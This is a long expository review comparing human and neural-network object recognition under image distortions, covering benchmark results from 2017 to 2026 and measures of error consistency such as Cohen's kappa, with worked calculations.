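Age also affects the score. Huber and colleagues tested 146 children aged 4 to 15 and nine adults, who together completed 23,474 trials with salt-and-pepper noise, eidolons and texture–shape conflict images. To suit young children, they showed each picture for 300 milliseconds and set no deadline for the answer. Children pointed to an icon on a printed sheet, and the experimenter clicked on it. The children earned coins and stars, and could stop after any block of 20 pictures.

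Accuracy rose with age, with the largest gain between the groups aged 4 to 6 and 7 to 9. The youngest children were less accurate than adults even on undistorted pictures, by an amount that depended heavily on the category. They recognised 36.36 percent of undistorted clocks, against 96.66 percent for adults, but came close to the adults on airplanes and cars. Noise reduced their accuracy by about the same proportion as it reduced the adults'. For example, a child whose accuracy falls from 80 to 60 percent and an adult whose accuracy falls from 100 to 75 percent have both lost a quarter of their accuracy.

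The 2023 journal version of *The developmental trajectory of object recognition robustness* points out a flaw in this relative measure. An observer who guesses at random does equally badly with and without noise, and so gets a perfect robustness score. Huber and colleagues therefore also report absolute accuracy. On the moderately and heavily distorted pictures, the two networks trained only on ImageNet scored 15 to 30 percent below even the youngest group. Children aged 13 to 15 scored about 65 percent, as did SWAG, a network trained on 3.6 billion images.

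Whether a network falls short of "human" accuracy can depend on whether it is compared with children or adults. Age has less effect on which pictures people get wrong. On noisy pictures, error consistency averaged 0.361 between people of different age groups and 0.127 between people and networks.

To avoid frustrating the children, Huber and colleagues used only photographs that at least two adults had recognised in earlier experiments. This favoured humans in the comparison because it removed many of the pictures on which a network might have beaten them. The adult baseline is also limited, with only three adults per experiment.

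### Objects in unusual poses

The clearest evidence on viewing time comes from Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues (2024), in *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*. They rendered 3D models of 51 objects without a background, both upright and turned to odd angles, and asked 24 people to choose between two names for each. Half of them saw each picture for 40 milliseconds and half for 150, and a mask followed each picture. Everyone then saw the same pictures with no time limit, and took 2 seconds on average to answer.

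| Observer | Upright | Unusual pose |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People, no time limit | 98.0% | 98.9% |
| People, 150 ms | 98.0% | 88.4% |
| People, 40 ms | 90.2% | 69.8% |
| Five image classifiers, average | 99.6% | 67.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100% | 97.7% |

With two answers to choose from, guessing gives 50 percent correct on average. If people guessed whenever they failed to recognise an object, their score of 69.8 percent at 40 milliseconds would mean that they recognised only about 40 percent of the rotated objects. The same calculation gives 77 percent at 150 milliseconds and 98 percent with no time limit.

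Ollikka and colleagues use these results to dispute the claim that machines have nearly caught up with people, noting that the 2021 benchmark gave people only limited time. But time can't be the whole explanation, because people were still 21 points ahead of the classifiers at 150 milliseconds, less than the benchmark allowed. The type of distortion, the other difference they name, probably matters too. Turning an object changes the structure of the whole image, whereas blur and most of the benchmark's other distortions mainly affect local detail.

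The choice of pictures also puts the classifiers at a disadvantage, because Ollikka and colleagues picked nearly half of the rotated views for being ones that another network, EfficientNet, got wrong. On the views that EfficientNet got right, the five classifiers averaged 80.0 percent. People with unlimited time were still nearly perfect, so they still did better, but by a smaller margin.

The gain from 150 milliseconds to unlimited viewing is not purely an effect of time. In the unlimited test, people were seeing each picture for the second time, and the two possible names were beside it from the start. Ollikka and colleagues expect the earlier glimpse to have made little difference. Seeing the names may have helped more, because a person can check the picture against each of them.

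The brain might use extra time to gather more evidence from a noisy signal, pass information back and forth between visual areas, or direct the eyes to one part of the object after another. Eye movements require exchanges with other brain regions. These exchanges seem to start no earlier than 150 milliseconds after the first glance, so they can't account for the improvement between 40 and 150 milliseconds.

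### Performance and competence

Cognitive scientists distinguish competence, what a person or machine can do under good conditions, from performance, what it actually does in a given test. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, uses the distinction to ask when a behavioural difference between people and machines reflects a real difference in capacity and when it is only superficial. A test can hide the competence of people or of machines. *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* summarises Firestone as arguing that this may result from how experimenters give the task to each.

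In the experiments above, people could get a trial wrong for reasons other than poor recognition. A person who recognises the bird but clicks too late gets the trial wrong. A four-year-old may see a clock clearly but not know which icon it belongs to. People also get tired, which, as *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance* points out, algorithms do not, and 1,280 trials of 2.2 seconds add up to 47 minutes without breaks. The networks were at a disadvantage in the first half of the 2018 experiments, because people saw pictures 256 pixels wide while the networks received only the central 224, about three-quarters of the area.

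Viewing time is the hardest of these factors to judge. The argument for a short display is that a standard network processes each image only once. With unlimited viewing time, people might do better than the network because of feedback and eye movements rather than better recognition in the first forward sweep. Geirhos and colleagues therefore limited their 2021 claim to "human feedforward performance", which they said the best models exceed on most of the datasets.

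The objection is that people outside a laboratory can nearly always look for longer than a fifth of a second, so the experiment reports a handicapped performance as the human level. Limiting viewing time doesn't fully remove feedback either. Ollikka and colleagues cite evidence that visual processing is mainly feedforward only for about the first 80 milliseconds, which leaves more than 100 milliseconds for feedback before the mask appears. Even people who saw rotated objects for 40 milliseconds made different errors from feedforward networks, though their accuracy was similar. For instance, the networks mistook a stretcher for a matchstick, apparently because of its legs, while most people got it right.

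How much the lack of feedback hurts a network's performance is also uncertain. In *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines*, Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2021) argue from a case study of visual reasoning that a mechanism can be sufficient for a task without being necessary, and that feedback may be less necessary than earlier work suggested. If so, a network's lack of feedback does not always explain why it does worse than people.

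Both sides have a point, because the right viewing time depends on the question. A psychologist who wants to know whether a network is a good model of recognition at a glance should limit people to a glance. An engineer who wants to know whether a machine can replace a human inspector should give the inspector as much time as the job allows. The brief display strengthens the 2018 finding that people beat networks on most distortions, since people won with hardly any time. A model's victory over the same people is weaker evidence, because they might have done better with longer viewing. Ollikka and colleagues used clean pictures of rotated objects, so their results don't show how much people would gain from extra time when images are noisy or blurred.

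Allowances for human error can go too far. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* warns of "anthropofabulation", the habit of scoring machines against an inflated idea of what people can do. Researchers who explain away every human error as a lapse of performance, but count every machine error as a lack of competence, have decided the result in advance. They can avoid this by also measuring people under the more generous conditions, as Ollikka and colleagues did.

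The fairness argument for brief viewing applies only to models that process a picture in a single pass. Vision-language models such as Gemini receive the picture with the possible answers, and Ollikka and colleagues suggest they may be able to reconsider the picture in light of those answers, as people do. This makes it hard to justify limiting people to 200 milliseconds when comparing them with these models.

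## Accuracy under distortion: how machines overtook people

In 2017 people recognised blurred and noisy pictures much better than neural networks did. By 2025 the best networks matched or beat the best human participants on most of the distortions in a benchmark built to be unfamiliar to the networks. Networks improved a great deal in those eight years, but the experiments also used different pictures, viewing times and training data, which affect whether people or networks score higher.

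### The human lead in 2017 and 2018

*A Study and Comparison of Human and Deep Learning Recognition Performance* (Dodge and Karam, 2017) tested 15 online workers and three networks on ten breeds of dog. The workers first looked through 250 clean example photographs, which they could view again while answering. They then had unlimited time to classify photographs with blur or with Gaussian noise, which shifts each pixel by a random amount drawn from a bell curve.

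The networks had already learned ImageNet's 1,000 categories. Dodge and Karam gave each network a new final layer for the ten breeds and trained it on the same 250 photographs. They also fine-tuned some copies by continuing the training on blurred or noisy versions. People named 92.9 percent of clean photographs correctly, about as many as the networks. On distorted photographs, people beat every network, including those fine-tuned on the distortion in the test. Blur lowered people's accuracy more than noise did, while the networks had more trouble with noise.

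Each picture first appeared at its strongest distortion. If the observer got it wrong, it came back later at the next weaker level, and once the observer got it right, all weaker levels counted as right too. This stopped people from recognising a distorted picture because they remembered a clearer one, but it also meant that a lucky guess raised their score at every weaker level. Someone guessing blindly among ten breeds would score 10 percent at the strongest level and, with up to five guesses per picture, 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41 percent, at the weakest of the five levels. A network that always gives the same answer would score 10 percent at every level, and the networks without fine-tuning put most of the strongly distorted pictures into one or two breeds. Dodge and Karam used the same procedure for people and networks to make the test fair, but it may still have favoured people.

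That advantage can't explain their next result. In *Can the early human visual system compete with Deep Neural Networks?* (2017), Dodge and Karam showed eight people in a laboratory pictures from eight easy categories, such as elephants and flamingos, for 100 milliseconds each. Networks fine-tuned on the distortions came close to people at most distortion levels but fell behind at the strongest, where nobody had yet had a second chance. Each picture was followed by a plain cross instead of a noise mask, so people may have kept processing an after-image for longer than 100 milliseconds. Li and colleagues cite Dodge and Karam's later article, *Human and DNN Classification Performance on Images With Quality Distortions* (2019), among the studies from the period when people vastly outperformed models.

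In 2018, Geirhos and colleagues compared people with three networks trained on ordinary ImageNet photographs (ResNet-152, VGG-19 and GoogLeNet) on a wider range of distortions. People and networks did about equally well when the pictures lost their colour or had their colours reversed. People had a small lead on low contrast, phase noise and power equalisation, and a larger one on uniform noise, blur, high-pass filtering, rotation and all three kinds of eidolon distortion.

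As the noise grew stronger, all three networks also concentrated their answers on a few categories, and ResNet-152 called almost every picture a bottle. People's answers stayed spread fairly evenly over the categories. Geirhos and colleagues measured this spread with the entropy of the answers, −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the share of answers that go to each category. The entropy is 4 bits when sixteen answers are equally common and 0 when every answer is the same. Adding randomness to a network's choices would spread its answers out again but make it much less accurate.

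Dodge and Karam objected to an earlier version of this comparison because the networks had never trained on distorted images, whereas the people might have seen some before. Geirhos and colleagues replied that many of these exact manipulations were new to people too. They also tested how training on distorted images affected the networks.

### Training on the test distortion

Geirhos and colleagues trained new networks from scratch, so they knew every picture used to train each one. The networks used the ResNet-50 design, with sixteen outputs instead of 1,000, and were trained on the roughly one-fifth of ImageNet that belongs to the sixteen categories. One network was trained only on photographs with uniform noise, another only on photographs with salt-and-pepper noise, and so on for nine kinds of picture, including undistorted ones. During training, a program distorted each photograph by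 an amount chosen at random from the levels used in the test. After 100 passes through the photographs, the researchers tested every network on every kind of picture at an intermediate strength. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for five of them.

| Test pictures | People | Network trained on clean colour photographs | Network trained on this distortion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
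| Uniform noise, width 0.35 | 45.6 | 6.2 | 80.3 |
| Contrast reduced to 5% | 47.6 | 13.1 | 89.4 |
| Phase noise, 90 degrees | 57.4 | 23.3 | 81.4 |
| Rotation by 90 degrees | 78.5 | 36.5 | 89.0 |
| Salt-and-pepper noise, 20% of pixels | Not tested | 6.1 | 79.4 |

Each specialised network beat people on the distortion it was trained on, but training on one kind of noise did not carry over to the other. The network trained on uniform noise scored 6.2 percent on salt-and-pepper noise, and the one trained on salt-and-pepper noise scored 10.2 percent on uniform noise. The uniform-noise network scored only 8.1 percent on clean colour photographs, probably in part because all its training pictures were grey and low in contrast. Doubling the length of training raised its score on uniform noise to 89.8 percent but its score on colour photographs to only 11.2 percent.

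Training on more varied images fixed part of this. A network trained half on colour photographs and half on images with uniform noise scored 97.9 percent on the photographs and 84.6 percent on the noisy images, but it still performed at chance on images with salt-and-pepper noise.

With enough examples, an ordinary network can therefore beat people on one distortion without learning to cope with others. Dodge and Karam's fine-tuned networks still lost to people, probably because they had only 250 photographs to learn from, compared with about a quarter of a million here. They also had to tell breeds of dog apart, which is harder than telling dogs from trucks.

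### The 52 models of 2021

For the model-vs-human benchmark, Geirhos and colleagues tested 52 models in 2021. Almost half were standard convolutional networks trained on ImageNet. The others differed in the amount of training data, the architecture or the training method. The table shows the accuracy of some of the 52 models, averaged over the 17 image sets.

| Observer | Training images | Accuracy |
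| --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-50 | 1.3 million | 55.9% |
| ViT-S, a small transformer | 1.3 million | 57.9% |
| ResNet-50 (SWSL) | 940 million | 67.7% |
| ViT-L, a large transformer | 1.3 million | 70.6% |
| CLIP | 400 million | 70.8% |
| Average person | | Between 70.8% and 73.3% |
| ViT-L | 14 million | 73.3% |
| Noisy Student | 300 million | 82.9% |

Only the last two models passed the human average. Noisy Student, a large convolutional network that learned mostly from labels assigned by another network, exceeded it by about ten points.

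More training data had the clearest effect. ResNet-50's accuracy rose by almost 12 points when its training set grew from 1.3 million to 940 million images. In a regression over all 52 models, those with large training sets were also more accurate (p < 10⁻⁸). But ViT-L, trained on 14 million images, beat both CLIP and the models trained on 940 million, so model size and training method must matter too.

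A vision transformer cuts a picture into patches and can combine information from any of them at once, while a convolutional network builds up from small neighbourhoods. Geirhos and colleagues describe the benefits of transformers and of extra data as additive. Their regression gives weaker support for the benefit of transformers, which had no significant overall advantage in accuracy (p = 0.86). In the same regression, the effect of extra data depended on the architecture. With 14 million training images instead of 1.3 million, ViT-L gained 2.7 points and the medium-sized ViT-B 1.1, whereas a ResNet-50 in the BiT family scored 9.5 points more than the standard one. The comparison included only five transformers, so these differences could easily come from details of how the developers trained the models.

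Self-supervised models learn from pictures without labels, for example by matching two altered versions of the same photograph. Most of the eight in the study did no better than ordinary networks, but the three SimCLR models did well on uniform noise, low contrast and high-pass filtering. Their training had included random cropping, colour changes and blur. When Geirhos and colleagues compared them with networks trained with labels and the same alterations, the advantage disappeared, so it came from the alterations rather than the lack of labels. This qualifies the 2018 finding that training on one kind of noise did not help with another, because training with blur and colour changes did help networks cope with noise.

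Adversarial training exposes a network to tiny changes calculated to fool it. Researchers had hoped this would make its vision more human-like in general. On the benchmark, mild adversarial training made almost no difference to average accuracy, and the strongest version lowered it from 54.5 to 50.1 percent. Rotating the pictures by 90 degrees halved the accuracy of adversarially trained networks.

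CLIP, which learned to match images with captions from the web, did well on distorted images, and Geirhos and colleagues investigated why. Its labels might have been better than ImageNet's, so they had CLIP relabel all 1.3 million ImageNet photographs and trained a ResNet-50 on the new labels. This network was no more robust than one trained on the original labels. Training on images and captions was not enough either, since a version of CLIP built on ResNet-50 did poorly on distorted images. The method seems to have worked only in combination with a transformer.

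The best models were more accurate than people on twelve of the image sets, including noise, contrast and rotation. People remained more accurate on the other five: sketches, edge pictures, silhouettes, blurred pictures and texture–shape conflict images. Their lead on the conflict images is doubtful, because it depends on counting shape as the right answer. In 2026, Xu and colleagues analysed the same benchmark with vision-language models included and found that models usually beat people on the easiest pictures, but people often still won under strong blur.

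The scoring rules may also have favoured people. The benchmark leaves out conditions in which people average below 20 percent, as well as undistorted pictures, on which models tend to do better than people. Machines could have had their largest lead in accuracy in some of these excluded conditions.

### LAION-C and the best human participants

By 2025, models trained on web images scored so well on older benchmarks that their results no longer clearly separated the models. Li and colleagues tested 58 vision models on LAION-C, along with two general-purpose models from 2024, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The table compares some of these models with the 19 human participants by percentage of correct answers, averaged over five distortion strengths. EVA-02 is one of the two strongest models, and ViT-H is the network that Li and colleagues later fine-tuned.

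| Distortion | Average person | Best person | EVA-02 | GPT-4o | ViT-H | ViT-H after fine-tuning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mosaic | 50.8 | 58.0 | 53.6 | 42.8 | 45.2 | 80.6 |
| Glitched | 71.0 | 78.7 | 78.2 | 65.1 | 69.8 | 96.8 |
| Vertical lines | 43.6 | 55.3 | 58.2 | 45.4 | 51.2 | 93.6 |
| Luminance checkerboard | 53.1 | 63.4 | 93.6 | 80.1 | 88.2 | 97.8 |
| Geometric shapes | 34.3 | 40.4 | 76.4 | 54.2 | 64.4 | 89.8 |
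| Stickers | 29.1 | 35.7 | 40.6 | 36.5 | 24.6 | 67.4 |
| All six | 47.0 | 55.2 | 66.8 | 54.1 | 57.3 | 87.7 |

EVA-02 beat the average person on all six distortions and the best person on four. It trailed the best person by half a point on glitched pictures, effectively a tie, and by about four points on mosaics. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which scored 50.2 percent overall, did better than the average person but worse than the best. An ordinary ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet scored 19.9 percent, so people were still ahead of that kind of network.

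The overall scores depend on which distortions Li and colleagues chose. EVA-02's lead over the best person comes mainly from checkerboards and geometric shapes. Across mosaics, glitches and vertical lines, the best human scores average 64 percent and EVA-02's average 63 percent.

Li and colleagues suggest that models recognise covered objects well because some of them were trained to fill in hidden parts of pictures. Their results only partly support this. BEiT-v2, which was trained this way, scored 43.8 percent on stickers, well above the best person, but 11.8 percent on geometric shapes, not far above chance. If this training were the main cause, it should have helped with both.

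They also suspect that the models use the background. When stickers hide more than nine-tenths of an object, a strip of water at the edge of the picture may be enough to suggest a boat. This is a legitimate success on a benchmark that counts correct labels, but it is weaker evidence that the model can recognise the object itself. Hiding the background and leaving only the uncovered pieces of the object would be a good test.

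Li and colleagues fine-tuned ViT-H on more than 336,000 ImageNet photographs with the six distortions applied. The network's accuracy rose on all six distortions and fell by only 0.6 points on clean photographs. It ended well above the best person's accuracy on every distortion.

The fine-tuned scores, like the human scores, are better understood as a lower bound on what is recognisable, though a much higher one. Li and colleagues call them an upper bound that no normal model can be expected to reach, but in their own results a smaller CLIP-based transformer without that fine-tuning scored 98.6 percent on luminance checkerboards, compared with 97.8 percent for the fine-tuned network. They also say that more careful fine-tuning might bring further gains.

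### Newer multimodal models

Results from 2026 suggest that people have lost one of the five leads they held in 2021. In *More Accurate, Less Human*, Athreya and Malladi (2026) tested 45 models on 80 of the silhouettes from the model-vs-human benchmark, and 34 were more accurate than the ten people who had classified the same pictures. The 23 closed commercial models in the test, such as Claude Opus 4.6, chose from a written list of the sixteen categories.

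With only 80 pictures, each one is worth 1.25 percentage points, and a model with a true accuracy of 75 percent could score nine points higher or lower by luck. Some of the 34 victories may therefore be accidental, though luck is unlikely to account for so many. Fifteen of the 45 models produce lists of features rather than answers, so Athreya and Malladi used labelled examples to work out the typical features each model produces for each category. The examples helped those 15 models. The commercial models got no such examples for this test, but the silhouettes have been public for years and could have been in their training data.

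People are still close to the best models at identifying the distortion itself. In *DistortBench* (2026), observers choose which of four distortions an image has, so guessing scores 25 percent. The best of 18 vision-language models, a version of Qwen3.5, scored 61.9 percent. The average person scored 60.2 percent, and a majority vote among people scored 65.7 percent. The vote covered only 233 samples, and its 95 percent confidence interval runs from 59.4 to 71.5, so its lead over the model is uncertain. A model can apparently be very good at recognising objects through a distortion without being much better than people at identifying the distortion.

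Current models also have weaknesses that the older distortions would not reveal. *VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) tested four families of open vision-language models on two sets of questions about pictures, altering the pictures in 49 ways. A mild frosted-glass blur lowered accuracy on one set by about 8 points on average. Enlarging a low-resolution copy or warping the picture as if it were rubber lowered accuracy by up to 34 points. Mild distortions that shift parts of the picture often lowered accuracy more than changes of brightness or colour that look much worse, so choosing test distortions by how bad they look would miss some of the most harmful ones.

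### What to compare a better-than-human model with

On the luminance checkerboards, the best person scored 63.4 percent and EVA-02 scored 30 points higher. Another model correctly identifies most of the pictures that EVA-02 gets wrong, so those pictures can still be recognised. For an engineer, the best available estimate of the accuracy achievable on a distortion is the highest score any observer has reached, whether that observer is a person, a general model or a network trained for the purpose.

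Human scores remain useful where people are ahead. On the most strongly distorted vertical-line pictures in LAION-C, people beat all the models that Li and colleagues tested, which shows that the pictures contained usable information that the models missed. The fine-tuned network also showed that this information was there, but it needed hundreds of thousands of examples. People had only a ten-minute warm-up with other distortions, so their result is also evidence that an observer can succeed without training on the distortion being tested.

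The model-vs-human benchmark includes a score called accuracy difference for psychologists, who want a model to match people rather than beat them. The score is the squared gap between a person's accuracy and the model's in each condition, averaged over people, conditions and image sets. Because of the squaring, a model that is 20 points better than people gets the same penalty, 0.04, as one that is 20 points worse. Noisy Student had by far the highest accuracy of the 52 models but came eighth on this measure. Its score of 0.040 matched that of a BiT network whose accuracy was 15 points lower. CLIP came first with 0.023 because its accuracy stayed closest to people's across conditions.

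## Measuring whether two observers fail on the same images

The hearing researcher David Green wanted to predict each individual response, an approach he called molecular psychophysics. Psychophysics is the study of how physical stimuli relate to what people perceive. In a molecular analysis, the researcher tries to predict whether a listener will detect a sound on a particular trial, whereas a molar analysis predicts only overall results, such as the percentage of sounds detected.

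Accuracy is a molar measure, and so is the more detailed confusion matrix, which counts how often an observer gives each answer to each category of picture. A confusion matrix can show that someone often mistakes cats for dogs, but not which cats. Error consistency, written κ (kappa), is a molecular measure that Geirhos and colleagues introduced in 2020.

### From answers to κ

The calculation needs two observers who have classified the same images, and it uses only whether each answer was right or wrong. The order of the images can differ between observers, and Geirhos and colleagues recommend shuffling it for each person because people get tired. If everyone saw the same images last, they would share errors caused by tiredness rather than by the images.

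Take a person and a model who both classify 160 images. The person is right on 120, the model is right on 128, and both are right on 104. Subtraction gives the remaining counts:

| | Model right | Model wrong | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Person right | 104 | 16 | 120 |
| Person wrong | 24 | 16 | 40 |
| Total | 128 | 32 | 160 |

Observed agreement is the share of images on which both observers are right or both are wrong. Here it is (104 + 16) / 160 = 0.75.

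Some of this agreement would occur even if the errors were unrelated. If the two accuracies are p₁ and p₂, both observers would be right by chance on a share p₁p₂ of the images and both wrong on a share (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂). In the example:

chance agreement = 0.75 × 0.80 + 0.25 × 0.20 = 0.65

Most of the agreement between the person and the model is therefore not evidence that they are similar. Chance agreement rises quickly with accuracy, reaching 0.905 for two observers who are each right 95 percent of the time.

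Error consistency compares the agreement beyond chance with the most there could be:

κ = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance) = (0.75 − 0.65) / (1 − 0.65) ≈ 0.29

This is Cohen's kappa, which Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960 to measure how well two people agree when they sort the same items. A κ of 1 means the observers succeed and fail on exactly the same images. Unrelated errors would produce a κ of 0 on average, and a negative κ means the observers tend to fail on different images. For example, two observers who are each right on five of ten pictures have a κ of 0.6 if they match on eight pictures, and −1 if they never match.

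The same result can be expressed in images. Unrelated errors would leave the person and the model both right on 96 images and both wrong on 8. They are in fact both right on 104 and both wrong on 16, so they share twice as many failures as expected. With fixed accuracies, each additional shared success always brings an additional shared failure. Athreya and Malladi use this to write κ as a rescaled covariance:

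κ = 2 × (share both right − p₁p₂) / (1 − chance) = 2 × (0.65 − 0.60) / 0.35 ≈ 0.29

In this form, κ measures whether the two observers find the same images hard. The name "error consistency" is slightly misleading because shared successes also count. Geirhos and colleagues chose the name because accurate observers make few errors, so the errors are the most informative about how the observers differ.

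When several people have seen the images, researchers usually calculate κ between the model and each person and average the results. Athreya and Malladi instead compare the model once with the share of people who got each image right. The choice hardly matters, since the two methods' results differed by at most 0.013 across their 45 models.

Pooling images from different conditions in one calculation matters much more. Suppose two observers with unrelated errors are each right on 95 percent of lightly blurred pictures and 55 percent of heavily blurred ones. Within each condition, κ is 0. If a researcher pools equal numbers of both kinds, each observer's accuracy is 75 percent, observed agreement is 0.705, chance agreement is 0.625, and κ is 0.21. This apparent consistency arises only because both observers find heavy blur harder than light blur. The model-vs-human benchmark avoids the problem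 by calculating κ within each condition before averaging. But the original photographs also differ in difficulty, so two observers who both struggle with small birds in busy scenes will have a positive κ even within a single condition.

### The values that κ can reach

The person and the model in the example could not have reached a κ of 1. The model is right on eight more images than the person, so they must differ on at least eight. Their agreement can be 152 / 160 = 0.95 at most, which gives:

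largest κ = (0.95 − 0.65) / 0.35 ≈ 0.86

At the other extreme, if they shared no failures, both would be right on 88 images and κ would be −0.29. In general, observed agreement must lie between |p₁ + p₂ − 1| and 1 − |p₁ − p₂|.

Qian, Geisler and Wei (2025), in *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation*, give a limit that depends only on the difference in accuracy, d:

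κ ≤ (1 − d)² / (1 + d²)

If two observers' accuracies differ by 20 percentage points, κ can be at most 0.62, and if they differ by 50 points, it can be at most 0.20. κ can reach these limits only when one accuracy is as far above 50 percent as the other is below it. In the worked example, d is 0.05 and the formula gives a limit of 0.90, a little above the true maximum of 0.86.

If exactly one observer is perfect, κ is 0 whatever the other's accuracy. Suppose the model gets all 160 images right and the person still gets 120. They agree on those 120 images, so observed agreement is 0.75. Chance agreement is 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 0, which is also 0.75, so the numerator of κ is 0. If both observers are perfect, κ is 0 divided by 0, which is undefined.

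An observer who makes no errors can't share any. On easy images, a model that does much better than people will also have a low κ, whichever few images it gets wrong. If the model gets a single image wrong, and a person gets that image wrong too, κ is only 0.04, almost the same as if the model's errors were unrelated to the person's.

### κ as a rate of copying

A κ of 0.29 is hard to interpret on its own. In *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025) explain κ using an imaginary pair of observers. On each image, the second observer copies the first with probability q, so that both are right or both are wrong, and otherwise answers independently.

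If both have the same accuracy, κ equals q. They always agree on copied answers, and on the others they agree at the chance rate, c. Observed agreement is therefore q + (1 − q)c, and:

κ = (q + (1 − q)c − c) / (1 − c) = q(1 − c) / (1 − c) = q

So two equally accurate observers would have a κ of 0.4 if one of them copied 40 percent of the other's results. The copying is only a way to interpret κ. The two observers of blurred pictures didn't copy each other, but their pooled κ was 0.21 because they found the same pictures hard.

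When the accuracies differ, Klein and colleagues show that the copying rate has to be multiplied by a correction factor. For right and wrong answers, it works out as:

κ = q × 2p₁(1 − p₁) / (1 − chance)

where p₁ is the accuracy of the observer whose answers are copied. The factor depends on who copies whom. If the model in the worked example copies the person, the factor is 0.375 / 0.35, or about 1.07, and a κ of 0.29 corresponds to copying 27 percent of the answers. If the person copies the model, the factor is 0.91 and the copying rate is 31 percent.

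The factor equals 1 if the observer being copied is right exactly half the time, because its numerator and denominator are then both 0.5, whatever the other observer's accuracy. Klein and colleagues therefore recommend comparing models with people on images that people get right about half the time. Suppose two models each copy 20 percent of a person's answers, but one is right on 50 percent of the images and the other on 90 percent. If the person's accuracy is 75 percent, the models' κ values are 0.15 and 0.25, so the more accurate model wrongly appears to be more like the person. If the person's accuracy is 50 percent, both values are 0.20.

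This makes κ easier to interpret but does not remove its upper limit. If a model copies answers from a person who is right on 50 percent of the images, half of the copied answers will be wrong. A model that is wrong on only 10 percent of the images therefore can't have copied more than 20 percent of its answers, so its κ can't exceed 0.20. A less accurate model could have a much higher κ. Researchers comparing models of very different accuracy still need to report the accuracies alongside κ.

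Klein and colleagues suggest aiming for a human accuracy of about 75 percent, and no more than 90. Psychophysicists commonly aim for a similar level because people lose motivation if they fail too often. The higher target makes the experiment easier to run, but brings back the correction factor. With people at 75 percent, the factor ranges from 0.75 for a model at 50 percent accuracy to 1.25 for one at 90 percent.

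### Which wrong answer they gave

Error consistency treats all wrong answers alike. If a person calls a bear a dog and a model calls it a knife, the measure counts them as agreeing, because both are wrong. *Measuring Error Alignment for Decision-Making Systems* (Xu, Bikakis and colleagues, 2024) compares this with marking a multiple-choice exam. If two students fail the same questions, those questions may simply have been the hardest. If they also chose the same wrong options, they may share a misunderstanding, or the questions may have misled them both in the same way.

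Their measure, misclassification agreement, uses only the images that both observers got wrong. In the worked example there are 16 of these. Suppose that they show bears and elephants, and that the observers gave these answers:

| | Model: dog | Model: cat | Model: bird | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Person: dog | 6 | 1 | 1 | 8 |
| Person: cat | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Person: bird | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
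| Total | 8 | 4 | 4 | 16 |

The observers chose the same wrong label on 6 + 2 + 2 = 10 images, a share of 0.625. Both of them favour "dog", so they would sometimes coincide by chance. The chance rate is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 0.25 + 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.375. The same correction as before gives:

misclassification agreement = (0.625 − 0.375) / (1 − 0.375) = 0.40

If the model had called all 16 animals knives, misclassification agreement would be 0, but κ would still be 0.29.

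The two measures often give conflicting results on real data. In 2024, Xu and colleagues compared pairs of observers on 14 image sets from the model-vs-human benchmark. Many pairs had a high κ but low misclassification agreement, mostly on heavily distorted images where both observers did badly. Other pairs had the opposite pattern, mostly where accuracy was high. When two observers share few errors, misclassification agreement can depend on a handful of images, so it is least reliable for the most accurate observers.

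Xu and colleagues (2026) found similar differences between people. At 5 percent contrast, people agreed strongly on which pictures they could recognise, but chose largely different wrong labels for the rest. This is probably because some objects remain visible at low contrast while others vanish, leaving people to guess. Under moderate eidolon distortion with partial coherence (Eidolon II), people agreed less about which pictures were hard, but when two people both failed on a picture, they tended to see the same wrong object. Researchers who looked only at κ would miss this agreement on wrong labels.

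Athreya and Malladi also use a simpler score, the share of images on which a model gives people's most common answer. When that answer is wrong, a model scores higher by repeating the mistake than by answering correctly. But the most common answer is usually correct, so the score largely follows accuracy.

All these measures need both observers to have seen the same images. Class-level error divergence, which Xu and colleagues introduced alongside misclassification agreement, needs only each observer's confusion matrix. It can therefore compare old experiments whose individual answers are lost, or errors on two different sets of images. For each category, it compares how the two observers' wrong answers are distributed. Here are the answers that a person and two models gave to the bears they failed to recognise, which need not be the same bears:

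| Wrong answer | Person | Model A | Model B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dog | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Cat | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Knife | 0 | 0 | 4 |

The calculation turns each column into shares, such as 0.75 dog and 0.25 cat for the person. It then uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far two distributions, P and Q, lie from their average, M:

JSD = ½ Σ P log₂(P / M) + ½ Σ Q log₂(Q / M)

The result is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no answer in common. The person's divergence is 0.19 from Model A, which mistakes bears for other animals, and 1 from Model B. To get a single score for all categories, Xu and colleagues (2026) average the divergences, giving more weight to categories with more errors.

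In practice, the formula first adds half an imaginary answer for every possible label, so that a label nobody chose doesn't get a probability of zero. With sixteen labels, this adds eight imaginary answers to the four real ones. The divergence from Model A falls from 0.19 to 0.05, and the divergence from Model B falls from 1 to 0.20. Observers who make few errors can therefore look much more alike than they are.

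This affects one of the measure's most interesting uses, comparing people's errors across different distortions, which κ can't do because the images differ. Xu and colleagues found that conditions of similar difficulty produced similar confusions, and that difficulty mattered more than the type of distortion, with effect sizes of 0.60 and 0.16. The moderately hard conditions resembled one another most. They warn that sparse errors may explain some of this resemblance, and the imaginary answers would push the result in the same direction.

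### The first comparison of people and networks

Geirhos and colleagues (2020) calculated κ for existing data. Ten people had classified the texture–shape conflict images, the edge pictures and the silhouettes. They gave the same pictures to sixteen standard convolutional networks trained on ImageNet, from AlexNet to ResNet-152. For conflict images, they counted the shape as the correct answer.

People agreed with one another well beyond chance on all three sets, and the networks agreed with one another even more. The highest κ between two networks was 0.793, for DenseNet-121 and ResNet-18, which have different designs and differ in depth by more than a hundred layers. But κ between people and networks was close to 0 on the conflict images and the edge pictures, and higher on the silhouettes.

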